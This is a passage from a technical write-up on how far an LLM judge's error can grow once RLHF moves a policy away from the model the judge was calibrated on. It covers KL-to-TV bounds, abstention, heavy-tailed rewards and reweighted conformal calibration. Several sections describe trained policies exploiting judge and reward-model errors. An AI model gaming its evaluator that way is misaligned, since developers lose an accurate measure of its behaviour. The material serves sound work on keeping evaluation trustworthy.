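average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference is usually the model as it was before RLHF. If the developer also calibrated the judge on that model's outputs, the KL in the objective is the same KL that the coverage bounds need.

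The objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective. For any policy π, the objective on prompt x equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π is π*.

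In the toy example, suppose the judge supplies the reward. It gives 1 to response C, the one where it disagrees with people, and 0 to A and B. Judge error is again the probability of C, which starts at 10%.

| β | Probability of C (judge error) | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The KL cannot exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30 here, because a policy that always answers C has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, that response stays at zero whatever its reward. The form of the solution rules out little else, since any policy with the same possible responses as the reference policy is optimal for some reward.

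At the exact optimum, the likelihood ratio between the two policies for a response to a given prompt depends only on the response's reward. If the reward is the judge's own score, responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, and the TV between the policies on that prompt equals the TV between their score distributions. Changes in the choice between synonyms that the judge scores equally would add nothing to this distance. Actual training stops short of the optimum and changes wording that has no effect on the reward, so the response-level TV can be much larger than the TV between the score distributions.

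The penalty also makes the optimal policy less sensitive to small errors in the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that without regularization, a tiny change in reward can make the optimal policy jump when several responses are tied for best. It also proves that adding an entropy term, which rewards randomness, restores continuity. A KL penalty has a similar effect. By the formula above, if no reward changes by more than ε, the logarithm of each response's probability changes by at most 2ε/β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.04, each probability changes by a factor of at most 1.65.

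### Why a penalty is not a budget

A KL budget is an upper limit on the divergence, such as 2 nats. Mroueh writes the training problem once with a penalty and once with a limit, and both solutions have the exponential form. In the version with a limit, β is replaced by a number chosen so that the KL equals the limit. Every β therefore corresponds to some budget, but that budget depends on the reward. In the toy example with β = 1, doubling the reward for C raises the KL from 0.07 to 0.41 nats, as does halving β.

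A penalty does imply a weak limit. The reference policy has a KL of zero from itself, so its objective is just its average reward. Any policy whose objective is at least as high must satisfy

KL ≤ (gain in average reward)/β.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL is at most 1/β. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), β values such as 0.04 are common in training with automatically checked answers, and a value of 1 is far above them. A β of 0.04 allows a KL of up to 25 nats, at which a typical response would be about 70 billion times as likely under the new policy as under the reference. Many reward models have no maximum score, in which case β alone gives no upper limit on the KL.

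The KL also depends on how long training runs. It starts at zero and may still be well below the optimal policy's KL if training stops early. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and found that the final reward was not monotone in the final KL, which it attributes to noise in training. A penalty also does not reliably keep a policy from exploiting a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a non-reasoning judge exploited its errors to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1.

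Some developers change the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets it to a recent copy of the policy, because otherwise the KL term comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. After the first reset, the penalty no longer measures the distance from the policy that generated the calibration set. Adding up the KL of each stage can underestimate that distance. For example, moving a normal distribution by one standard deviation gives a KL of 0.5 nats, but four such moves in the same direction give a KL of 8 nats from the start, although the four stages add up to only 2. TV distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the total is never more than the sum of the stages. It is safer still to keep a copy of the calibration policy and measure from it directly.

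Other developers drop the penalty, at least when training models to reason. *Scaling Up RL* cites four works that argue for dropping it, but keeps it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The difference in accuracy can be small. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 53.4% on mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. These examples come from tasks with checkable answers, so they are poor evidence of how often developers drop the penalty when training on human preferences. The coverage bounds apply with or without a penalty, as long as the final distance between the policies is measured.

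### From tokens to whole responses

The bounds use the KL of a whole response, while training code often handles KL token by token. The chain rule connects the two. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the KL of a sequence is the expected sum of its tokens' KLs, where each token's KL is conditional on the preceding text and the new policy generates that text. A KL of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, and 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

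Multiplying the average per-token KL by the average response length can give the wrong KL per response. Suppose half of all responses have 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each, and the other half have 900 tokens at 0.02. The KL per response is (1 + 18)/2 = 9.5 nats. Multiplying the averages gives 0.015 × 500 = 7.5 nats, which is too low because the longer responses also have a higher KL per token.

Much of the change may be concentrated in a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, left the next-token distribution nearly the same at more than 83% of positions, compared with over 98% for SimpleRL, a more conservative method. The differences were largest near the start of a response and rose again slightly at the end.

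Sparse changes can still add up to a large distance. If 2% of the positions in a 5,000-token response changed by 0.1 nats each, the total would be 10 nats. Sparse changes can also determine whether the answer is right. When *Sparse but Critical* inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into text from the base model, accuracy rose step by step to the trained model's level. The reverse swap returned it to the base model's level.

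### Trust regions for long responses

Response length causes the same problem in research on training stability. In reinforcement learning, a recent copy of the policy generates a batch of responses, which the training algorithm uses to update the policy. The update relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the policy stays close to that copy, within what researchers call a trust region. Classical bounds on the approximation error grow with the square of the response length.

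Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with 4,096 tokens, a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, and a maximum reward of 1. The classical bound on the error is 1,677. Their first improved bound grows with length to the power 1.5 and gives 35. Another bound, which also uses the distance between whole responses, grows only in proportion to length. It gives 8.2 for a KL of 0.01 nats per response, or 4.1 if the TV is known to be 0.05. Even 4.1 is more than four times the maximum reward. Because all of their bounds depend on the largest change at any single token, they propose leaving a whole response out of the update if the change at any token exceeds a limit.

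Judge error is easier to bound. In the same example, it rises by at most 5 percentage points, which is the TV between whole responses, regardless of their length. If the developer knows only the KL limit per token, the bound depends on length. Over 4,096 tokens, that limit allows 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41 nats per response. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so judge error rises by at most 45 percentage points. Using the figure of 0.01 nats for whole responses instead gives a bound of 7 percentage points.

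Common training algorithms do not enforce even the per-token limit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method, ignores an update once the sampled token's probability ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ratio is a poor measure of TV. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, which is outside the range even though only about 0.01 of probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of probability, but the ratio is 0.81 and stays within the range. Their alternative estimates the TV or KL at each token and blocks updates that would push it past a limit.

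Both papers measure distance from the copy of the policy that generated the latest batch, not from the policy that generated the calibration set. A thousand updates that each stay within a TV of 0.001 for whole responses could together produce a TV of 1. Trust regions may keep training stable, but they do not limit how far the final policy is from the policy the developer used to calibrate the judge.

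### Estimating the KL, and with what error

The plain estimator of KL averages −log r over responses sampled from the new policy, where r is the reference policy's probability of the response divided by the new policy's. It is correct on average, but a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative. K3, a popular alternative by John Schulman, adds r − 1 to each term, which averages zero and makes every term non-negative. A third method computes the exact KL over all possible next tokens at each position of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token.

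*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared these estimators on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after training it to write positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats per response. With one sampled response for each of 512 prompts, the plain estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats and the exact-token method 0.11. Schulman's estimator averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It did poorly because of rare responses. A response that is 1,000 times as likely under the reference policy as under the new one contributes −6.9 to the plain estimate but 992 to Schulman's. In this test, 512 responses were enough to measure the KL within about 0.3 nats using either the plain estimator or the exact-token method.

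Training requires the gradient of the KL, or how the KL changes with the model's weights, and an accurate estimate of the KL can still give an inaccurate gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that the result depends on where the code puts the penalty. If the code subtracts the plain estimate from the reward, the gradient is correct on average. If it adds the same estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient averages zero, which amounts to no penalty. Models trained that way were unstable at several values of β. GRPO as commonly implemented puts Schulman's estimate in the loss, which also gives a biased gradient, though training remained stable.

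*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of Schulman's estimator with the gradient of another estimator to remove the bias when the samples come from the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reweights the samples to remove it when they come from an older copy of the policy. Two runs with the same reported β may therefore have quite different penalties, which is another reason to measure the final KL instead of inferring it from the settings.

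The measurement should use the probabilities with which the deployed system generates text. Qi and colleagues found that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign different token probabilities even with identical weights. Sampling settings also change these probabilities. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and gives the rest zero probability. If the reference policy wrote the calibration responses that way and the new policy can choose a token that the reference would have cut, the KL is infinite, although the TV may still be small.

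## From a KL budget to the worst possible judge error

The coverage bounds require a TV distance, but RLHF penalizes KL, and most training code reports KL. A developer may therefore start from a KL budget and want to know the worst judge error it permits. Two classical inequalities bound TV in terms of KL. A third bound uses KL directly and is never worse than either.

### Converting KL into TV

By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so judge error that starts at α can rise to at most α + √(KL/2). For a judge with 10% error and a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the limit is 32%. At 2 nats or more, √(KL/2) is at least 1, so the inequality gives no information about TV. For this judge, the error bound already reaches 100% at 1.62 nats, because the error starts at 10%.

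The inequality holds with KL taken in either direction. In the toy example, the KL of 0.154 limits TV to at most 0.28, the reverse KL of 0.117 limits it to at most 0.24, and the actual TV is 0.2. The inequality also holds after averaging over prompts, because the square root is concave. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF with delayed feedback, writes out this averaging step.

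The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound because it stays below 1 for every finite KL. It is tighter than Pinsker's bound above about 1.6 nats, but looser by a factor of up to √2 at small KL. For a judge with α = 10%, α plus the bound on TV reaches 100% at 1.66 nats, so Bretagnolle–Huber improves on Pinsker only between 1.59 and 1.66 nats. With α = 1%, it remains useful up to 3.9 nats.

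Many papers use a weaker version, 1 − ½exp(−KL), which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) attributes to Tsybakov. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* takes the smaller of this bound and Pinsker's. In its simulations, the true TV never exceeded the smaller bound, but at small KL that bound was about ten times the true TV.

### Reducing the policies to two coins

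Both inequalities discard a useful fact, which is how rare the judge's errors were to begin with. To use it, sort all examples into those where the judge is wrong and those where it is right. Errors have probability α under the reference policy and q under the new one. The KL between the policies then splits exactly into three parts:

KL = kl(q‖α) + q × (KL among the errors) + (1 − q) × (KL among the correct verdicts).

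The first part is the divergence between two biased coins,

kl(q‖α) = q ln(q/α) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

The other two parts measure how much the policy has changed within each group, and neither can be negative, so the new error must satisfy kl(q‖α) ≤ KL.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which means that summarizing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) use the same reduction to prove limits on statistical estimation. They show that it holds for averages over many pairs of distributions, so a developer needs only the average error and the average KL over prompts. They also show that it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of human raters who disagree with the judge.

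In the toy example, judge error rises from 10% to 30%, and kl(0.3‖0.1) accounts for 0.1537 of the total 0.1540 nats. The remaining 0.0003 or so comes from responses A and B, whose likelihood ratios differ slightly. The coin bound gives a worst case of 30.03%, almost exactly the true error, while Pinsker's inequality gives 38%.

No formula gives q directly, but according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a computer can invert kl numerically. For a judge with 10% error, the worst cases are as follows.

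| KL budget (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Coin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.4% | 40.8% | 25.7% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| 2.30 | no limit | no limit | 100% |

The last row is ln(1/α). A policy that writes only responses on which the judge errs, in their original proportions, makes each of them 1/α times as likely, so its KL is ln(1/α). From that point on, a bound based on KL alone can't rule out a 100% error rate. The limit rises slowly as the judge improves, to 4.6 nats at 1% error and 6.9 nats at 0.1%. At the 6.76 nats that Amini and colleagues measured for GPT-2, the bound rules out a 100% error rate only if the judge's original error was below about 0.12%.

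The KL budget must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. To keep a judge's error below 15% when it starts at 10%, the KL must stay under about 0.012 nats per response, or 0.000024 nats per token for a 500-token response. If the judge compares two answers from the new policy, the budget is halved to 0.006 nats per answer.

For small budgets, the largest rise in error is roughly √(2α(1 − α)KL). Pinsker's inequality is the same expression with α = ½, the value at which it is largest, and so it is least accurate for good judges. With 1% error and 0.01 nats, the coin bound gives 2.7% and Pinsker's inequality 8.1%. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, for which Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof, is

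q ≤ α + √(KL/φ), with φ = ln((1 − α)/α)/(1 − 2α).

For α = 10%, φ is 2.75, compared with the constant 2 in Pinsker's inequality. At 0.5 nats, the refined bound on the judge's error is 52.7%, which is not far above the exact value of 49.5% and can be computed with only a calculator.

The coin bound also limits how far error can fall, but this limit is much looser. A policy that avoids all the judge's errors and otherwise keeps the reference proportions has a KL of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Making the judge always wrong takes about twenty times as much KL.

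### Which rewards lead to the worst case

The coin bound is exact when all errors share one likelihood ratio and all correct verdicts share another. KL-regularized training produces such a policy if the reward is 1 when the judge errs and 0 otherwise. By the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of an error become

q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) × α/(1 − α).

With β = 1, odds of 1:9 become e:9, a probability of 23%, as in the earlier table for the toy policy. The first four worst cases in the table above correspond to β of about 2.4, 0.88, 0.46 and 0.33, all far above common settings such as 0.04.

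*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the corresponding formula for any 0/1 reward under GRPO. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation on each prompt, which changes the factor to exp(1/(β × standard deviation)). If the judge errs 10% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3, and at β = 1 the factor is 28 instead of 2.7. The first round's optimum then has an error of 76%. Later rounds use the new policy's standard deviation, and iterating the formula brings the error down to about 45%. The same β can allow quite different amounts of judge error under two algorithms.

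Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics with a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 0.1. At that β the factor is at least e²⁰, so the exact optimum would almost always solve any question that the original model solved even occasionally. In the actual run, the success rate on test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. A given run may thus fall far short of the worst case that the KL permits.

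The coin bound is also looser when the judge finds some prompts harder than others. Suppose the judge errs on 20% of responses for half the prompts and never errs on the rest. With β = 1 and a reward for errors, its error rate on the hard half rises to 40%. The overall rate is then 20.2% at an average KL of 0.055 nats, where the bound is 21.2%. In the extreme case, the judge is wrong on a tenth of prompts whatever the policy writes and right on the rest, so no change of policy can raise its error rate.

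No developer would reward judge errors on purpose, so the effect of an ordinary reward matters more. Imagine that, for every prompt, people and the judge sort 100 reference responses like this:

| | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 50 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 40 |

Judge error is 10% under the reference policy. If the reward is the judge's approval and β is close to zero, the optimal policy produces only the 58 kinds of response that the judge approves, and error rises to 8/58, or 14%. If the reward is human approval instead, the optimal policy produces only the 52 kinds that people approve, and error falls to 2/52, or 4%. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.54 nats from the reference, and the worst possible judge error at that divergence is 52%.

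This example is more favorable than many real cases would be, because it assumes that the judge gives the same score to every response it approves, good or bad. A judge with graded scores may give its highest scores to responses that exploit it, and a policy optimized for high scores would then move towards the errors.

### When the judge abstains

For a judge that abstains, each case has three outcomes: a wrong verdict, a correct verdict or no verdict. Let a be the acceptance rate under the reference policy and α the selective error there, and let a′ and c be the same quantities under the new policy. The KL between the two three-way distributions is kl(a′‖a) + a′ × kl(c‖α). By data processing, this cannot exceed the KL between the policies, and rearranging gives

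kl(c‖α) ≤ (KL − kl(a′‖a))/a′.

This is a short derivation from the coin bound. The developer can measure a′ without human labels.

If nobody has measured a′, the bound must allow for the worst value it could take. Minimizing over a′ shows that a selective error of c is possible only if

KL ≥ −ln(1 − a + a × exp(−kl(c‖α))).

Setting c = 1 gives the KL divergence at which the guarantee becomes empty, −ln(1 − a(1 − α)). For the ChatArena judges of Jung and colleagues, with a = 0.632 and α = 0.15, this is 0.77 nats. Under the reference policy, the judges give an accepted, correct verdict on 53.7% of cases. A policy that avoids those cases and keeps the others in proportion has a KL divergence from the reference of −ln(1 − 0.537) = 0.77 nats. Under that policy, the judges would give verdicts on about 20% of cases, and every verdict would be wrong.

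Below that point, the worst selective error is about 22% at 0.01 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 78% at 0.5 nats. If a judge had the same 15% error but never abstained, its worst case would be 33% at 0.1 nats, and its guarantee would last until 1.90 nats. A judge that SCOPE calibrated to 10% error with a 25% acceptance rate would lose its guarantee at 0.25 nats. For small budgets, abstaining is roughly equivalent to dividing the budget by the acceptance rate.

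Developers should therefore track the acceptance rate as well as the KL. Any change in acceptance accounts for part of the divergence and leaves less for new errors. If the ChatArena judges' acceptance rose from 63% to 80% at a KL of 0.1 nats, that change alone would account for 0.067 nats, and the worst possible selective error would fall from 38% to 26%. A small fall in acceptance is less reassuring, since the worst case at 0.1 nats itself involves a fall from 63% to 59%.

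Monitoring coverage also matters in practice because selective error can stay on target while the judge abstains on almost every case. The developer must then pay for people or a stronger model to decide those cases.

### Gaps between ratings

A judge that gives ratings can be wrong by a little or a lot, so the average gap between its rating and the human one may matter more than an error rate. Mroueh's 2024 paper on policy alignment gives a bound for such quantities. If a quantity is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning roughly that its extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then its average changes by at most

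√(2σ² × KL).

On a scale from 1 to 5, σ = 2 is always valid because it is half the range of the gap. A KL of 0.1 nats can then raise the average gap by up to 0.89 points, the same limit that Pinsker's inequality gives. If the gap varies less and σ = 0.8 is valid, the limit is 0.36 points. If the gap has slightly heavier (sub-gamma) tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to KL. The refined Pinsker inequality is the same square-root bound applied to a 0/1 error, with the smallest σ that is valid for that error.

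The bound can also show that part of an improvement is real. Suppose σ = 0.8 is valid for the signed gap, which is the judge's rating minus the human rating. If training raises the judge's average rating by 0.6 points at a KL of 0.1 nats, at most 0.36 of those points can come from a wider gap, so the average human rating must have risen by at least 0.24 points.

For reward models with no maximum score, much depends on how common extreme values are.

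### Why heavy tails can defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget achieves at least that reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy may be no better than the reference policy.

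The proof slightly increases the probability of rare, extreme rewards. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. Those rewards average 2,000, so the average reward rises by about 2. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ also adds about 2, with a KL divergence of only 0.000013 nats. Repeating the step with ever rarer rewards brings the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, and a larger increase in their probability would raise the average further.

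Judge error cannot behave this way, because each error counts as 1 however bad the response is. Raising the probability of an event from one in a million to one in a thousand adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Ratings from 1 to 5 are also safe because they are bounded. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the tails are light, the change in the average goes to zero as KL does, and note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure.

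A judge with unbounded scores has no such protection, so Kwa and colleagues tested how real reward models behave. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The results for random token sequences were less clear but still consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. These are older, fairly small models, and the tests measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of its error.

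The same example shows that KL bounds can be far too loose. At 13.35 nats, the coin bound puts no useful limit on the error of any realistic judge. But the policy has replaced only 1% of Llama's responses, so the TV distance is at most 0.01 and judge error can rise by at most one percentage point. When training makes a small share of responses enormously more likely, the TV bound is far tighter than the KL bound. A developer with both models' probabilities can compute both bounds and use the smaller.

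### Calibrating for the shift in advance

A developer can allow for a KL budget in the calibration, just as they can for a known TV distance. Cauchois and colleagues show how to do this for KL and several similar divergences. For a target miss rate α and a budget ρ, they find the lower rate α₀ at which kl(α‖α₀) = ρ, and calibrate to it. Any new policy within ρ nats then has a miss rate of at most α. For example, to keep the miss rate at or below 10% for any policy within 0.05 nats, the developer calibrates at about 3.1%.

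The stricter level depends only on α and ρ, not on the judge, the task or the distribution of scores, because the argument reduces every shift to the same two coins. In the example with nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, moving from the eighth score to the ninth protects against a KL of up to 0.044 nats. For a larger budget, no finite threshold is enough, and the developer needs more labels.

For a 10% target, the requirements grow quickly.

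| KL budget (nats) | Calibration level | Fewest labelled examples for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.026% | about 3,800 |
| 1 | 0.00018% | about 570,000 |

These figures include a small correction for sample size. Cauchois and colleagues show that without it, coverage can fall short by an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1), or about 0.4 percentage points for a budget of 0.05 nats and 500 examples.

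If the policy moves further than planned, the guarantee weakens gradually. A judge calibrated at 3.1% for a budget of 0.05 nats has a worst-case error of 13.5% if the KL is actually 0.1 nats. For a judge that abstains, the same approach lowers the permitted selective error. With the ChatArena figures and a budget of 0.05 nats, the error under the reference policy would have to be about 4.6% for the 15% target to hold, and lower still once the stricter threshold reduces acceptance.

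Cauchois and colleagues motivate the method with a test on nine regression datasets. They calibrated intervals for 95% coverage, then reweighted the test examples by an exponential function of their features. Even with mild reweighting, coverage often fell below the target, sometimes badly. The optimal policy in KL-regularized RLHF also reweights responses by an exponential function, in this case of their reward, so the test is a reasonable small-scale analogue of RLHF.

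In most applications the hardest part is choosing ρ, since nobody knows how far future data will shift. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it by searching the calibration data for regions where the scores are unusually high. With language models, the developer can measure the KL after training. The method fails if the KL is infinite, a limitation that Aolaritei and colleagues point out for this family of divergences.

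A developer who guards against every possible shift also ignores much of what they know. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, argue that guarding against the worst joint change in inputs and labels can be far too conservative. They reweight the calibration examples to correct for the change in inputs, and assume the worst only about how labels depend on inputs. For a judge, the inputs are prompts and responses, and the two policies' probabilities give the exact weights. No allowance for labels is necessary if human standards stay fixed. If those standards might drift by up to 0.01 nats for each response, the developer would calibrate the reweighted scores to a target error of 6.3% to keep the actual error below 10%.

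## Reweighting the calibration set with exact likelihood ratios

The bounds so far hold for every policy at a given distance from the reference, including one that concentrates on the judge's errors. A developer who has both models can avoid this worst-case assumption, because the models' probabilities show which calibration responses the new policy writes more often. In the toy example, suppose the developer has labelled 450 reference responses of type A, 360 of type B and 90 of type C, and the judge is wrong only on C. Weighting each response by its likelihood ratio gives the 90 errors a combined weight of 270 out of 900, which matches the new policy's true error rate of 30%. If the judge were wrong only on A, the same calculation would show its error rate falling from 50% to 40%, while the TV bound would allow a rise to 70%.

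### The weighted threshold

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved a conformal guarantee for this kind of weighting. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels for each input stays the same. A judge's input is a prompt with its response, so this is the earlier assumption that human standards stay fixed.

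The weight of a calibration response is its likelihood ratio, exp(new log-probability − old log-probability). Here are five calibration responses sorted by score, again the gap between the judge's rating and the human one.

| Response | Score | Old log-probability | New log-probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −52.3 | −53.2 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −47.1 | −47.6 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −60.8 | −61.0 | 0.82 |
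| 4 | 0.9 | −55.4 | −55.3 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −49.9 | −49.2 | 2.01 |

Suppose the target coverage is 60%, low enough for five examples to be useful. Ordinary split conformal prediction rounds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 up to 4 and uses the fourth score, 0.9, as the threshold. If the judge rates a new answer 3.4, the human rating should be a 3 or a 4.

The weighted version also needs the new answer's weight. Suppose its log-probability is 0.2 higher under the new policy, which gives it a weight of 1.22. The six weights add up to 6.17, and 60% of that is 3.70. In order of increasing score, the first four responses' weights add up to only 2.94, and the fifth brings the total to 4.95, so the threshold is the fifth score, 1.6. The human rating may now be anything from 2 to 5. The interval is wider because the new policy is more likely to produce the kind of response on which the judge did worst.

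To see why this works, suppose the six examples are shuffled so that we can't tell which one the new policy wrote. The probability that the new policy wrote a particular example is that example's weight divided by the sum of the weights. The new example's score is therefore at or below the weighted 60% quantile of all six scores with probability at least 60%. Because the new score is unknown, the procedure treats it as infinite, which never lowers the threshold. With equal weights, this is the ranking argument behind ordinary split conformal prediction.

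Each new answer gets its own threshold because the threshold depends on that answer's weight. In the example, an answer that is more than 3.3 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one has no finite threshold, so the procedure reports every possible rating. By contrast, the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues cannot depend on the responses.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They drew test points with probabilities that rose or fell exponentially with two of the variables, the same kind of shift that Cauchois and colleagues used. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the test points and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weights, about as much as expected with a smaller calibration set.

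### How exact the ratios are

In most applications the likelihood ratio is unknown, so people usually estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its odds into a ratio. This gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data, but Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, point out that such estimates may be inaccurate for high-dimensional data such as images, and that the error carries over into coverage. Text is also high-dimensional, but a language model assigns a probability to any response, so when comparing policies the developer can compute the ratio instead of estimating it.

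Like the KL measurement, the ratio is exact only if it reflects the sampling settings, which include temperature as well as top-p truncation. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.8 and there is only one alternative, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.94. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that the sampling software report the distribution it drew from. It also recommends passing on the token IDs instead of the text, because converting text back into tokens may split it differently.

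The mismatch that Qi and colleagues found between generation and training software remains even with the right settings. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to low-level code, the order in which the programs add numbers, and numerical precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where even the most likely token differed between the two programs.

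A bias of 0.001 nats per token in the log-probabilities adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which makes the weight wrong by a factor of 1.65. This factor grows with length, so long responses would get too much or too little weight compared with short ones. It would cancel only if it were the same for every response, because only relative weights matter. It is safest to save the token probabilities when the reference policy generates the calibration responses, and to score the same tokens under the new policy with the same software.

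Lei and Candès proved that errors in the weights reduce average coverage by at most half the average absolute error. Weights that average 1 and are off by 0.1 on average therefore reduce it by at most 5 percentage points. The actual loss is often much smaller, because errors affect coverage only if they are related to the scores. In one simulation in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), the estimated weights gave a distribution 0.058 in TV from the true one, but shifted the score distribution by less than 0.003.

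Hidden reasoning makes the exact ratio harder to get. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer that the user sees, and nobody can compute the probability of the answer alone, because it is a sum over every chain that could have led to it. The developer can instead treat the reasoning and the answer as one response and use their joint ratio. The guarantee still holds, since people and the judge respond to the answer in the same way whatever reasoning came before it. But the weights become much more uneven, because the KL of the reasoning is added to that of the answer.

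Outsiders often cannot compute the weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let users obtain the probability of a given text under their chat models. Weighting also cannot correct for responses that the reference policy never produces, because the calibration set contains none of them.

### How many labels reweighting needs

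Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio stays close to its average, which is the KL. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 148 samples, and 13.5 nats requires about 730,000. By this estimate, 500 labels are enough for a divergence of about 6.2 nats.

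The exponential appears because a typical response from the new policy is about exp(KL) times as likely under that policy as under the reference. The reference policy writes such a response only about once in exp(KL) attempts, so a much smaller sample will probably contain none. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that if the weights from such a sample are rescaled to add up to 1, the estimate puts all its probability on responses with low ratios, which the new policy hardly ever writes.

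This failure is not visible in a simple weighted average. Weighted conformal prediction remains valid, but its threshold becomes infinite and therefore uninformative. For a 90% target, the threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least nine times the weight of the new response. The weights of n calibration labels add up to about n on average, and the new response typically has a weight of about exp(KL), so a developer needs roughly 9 × exp(KL) labels, or about 1,300 at a KL of 5 nats. With 500 labels, the threshold for a typical response is finite only up to about 4 nats.

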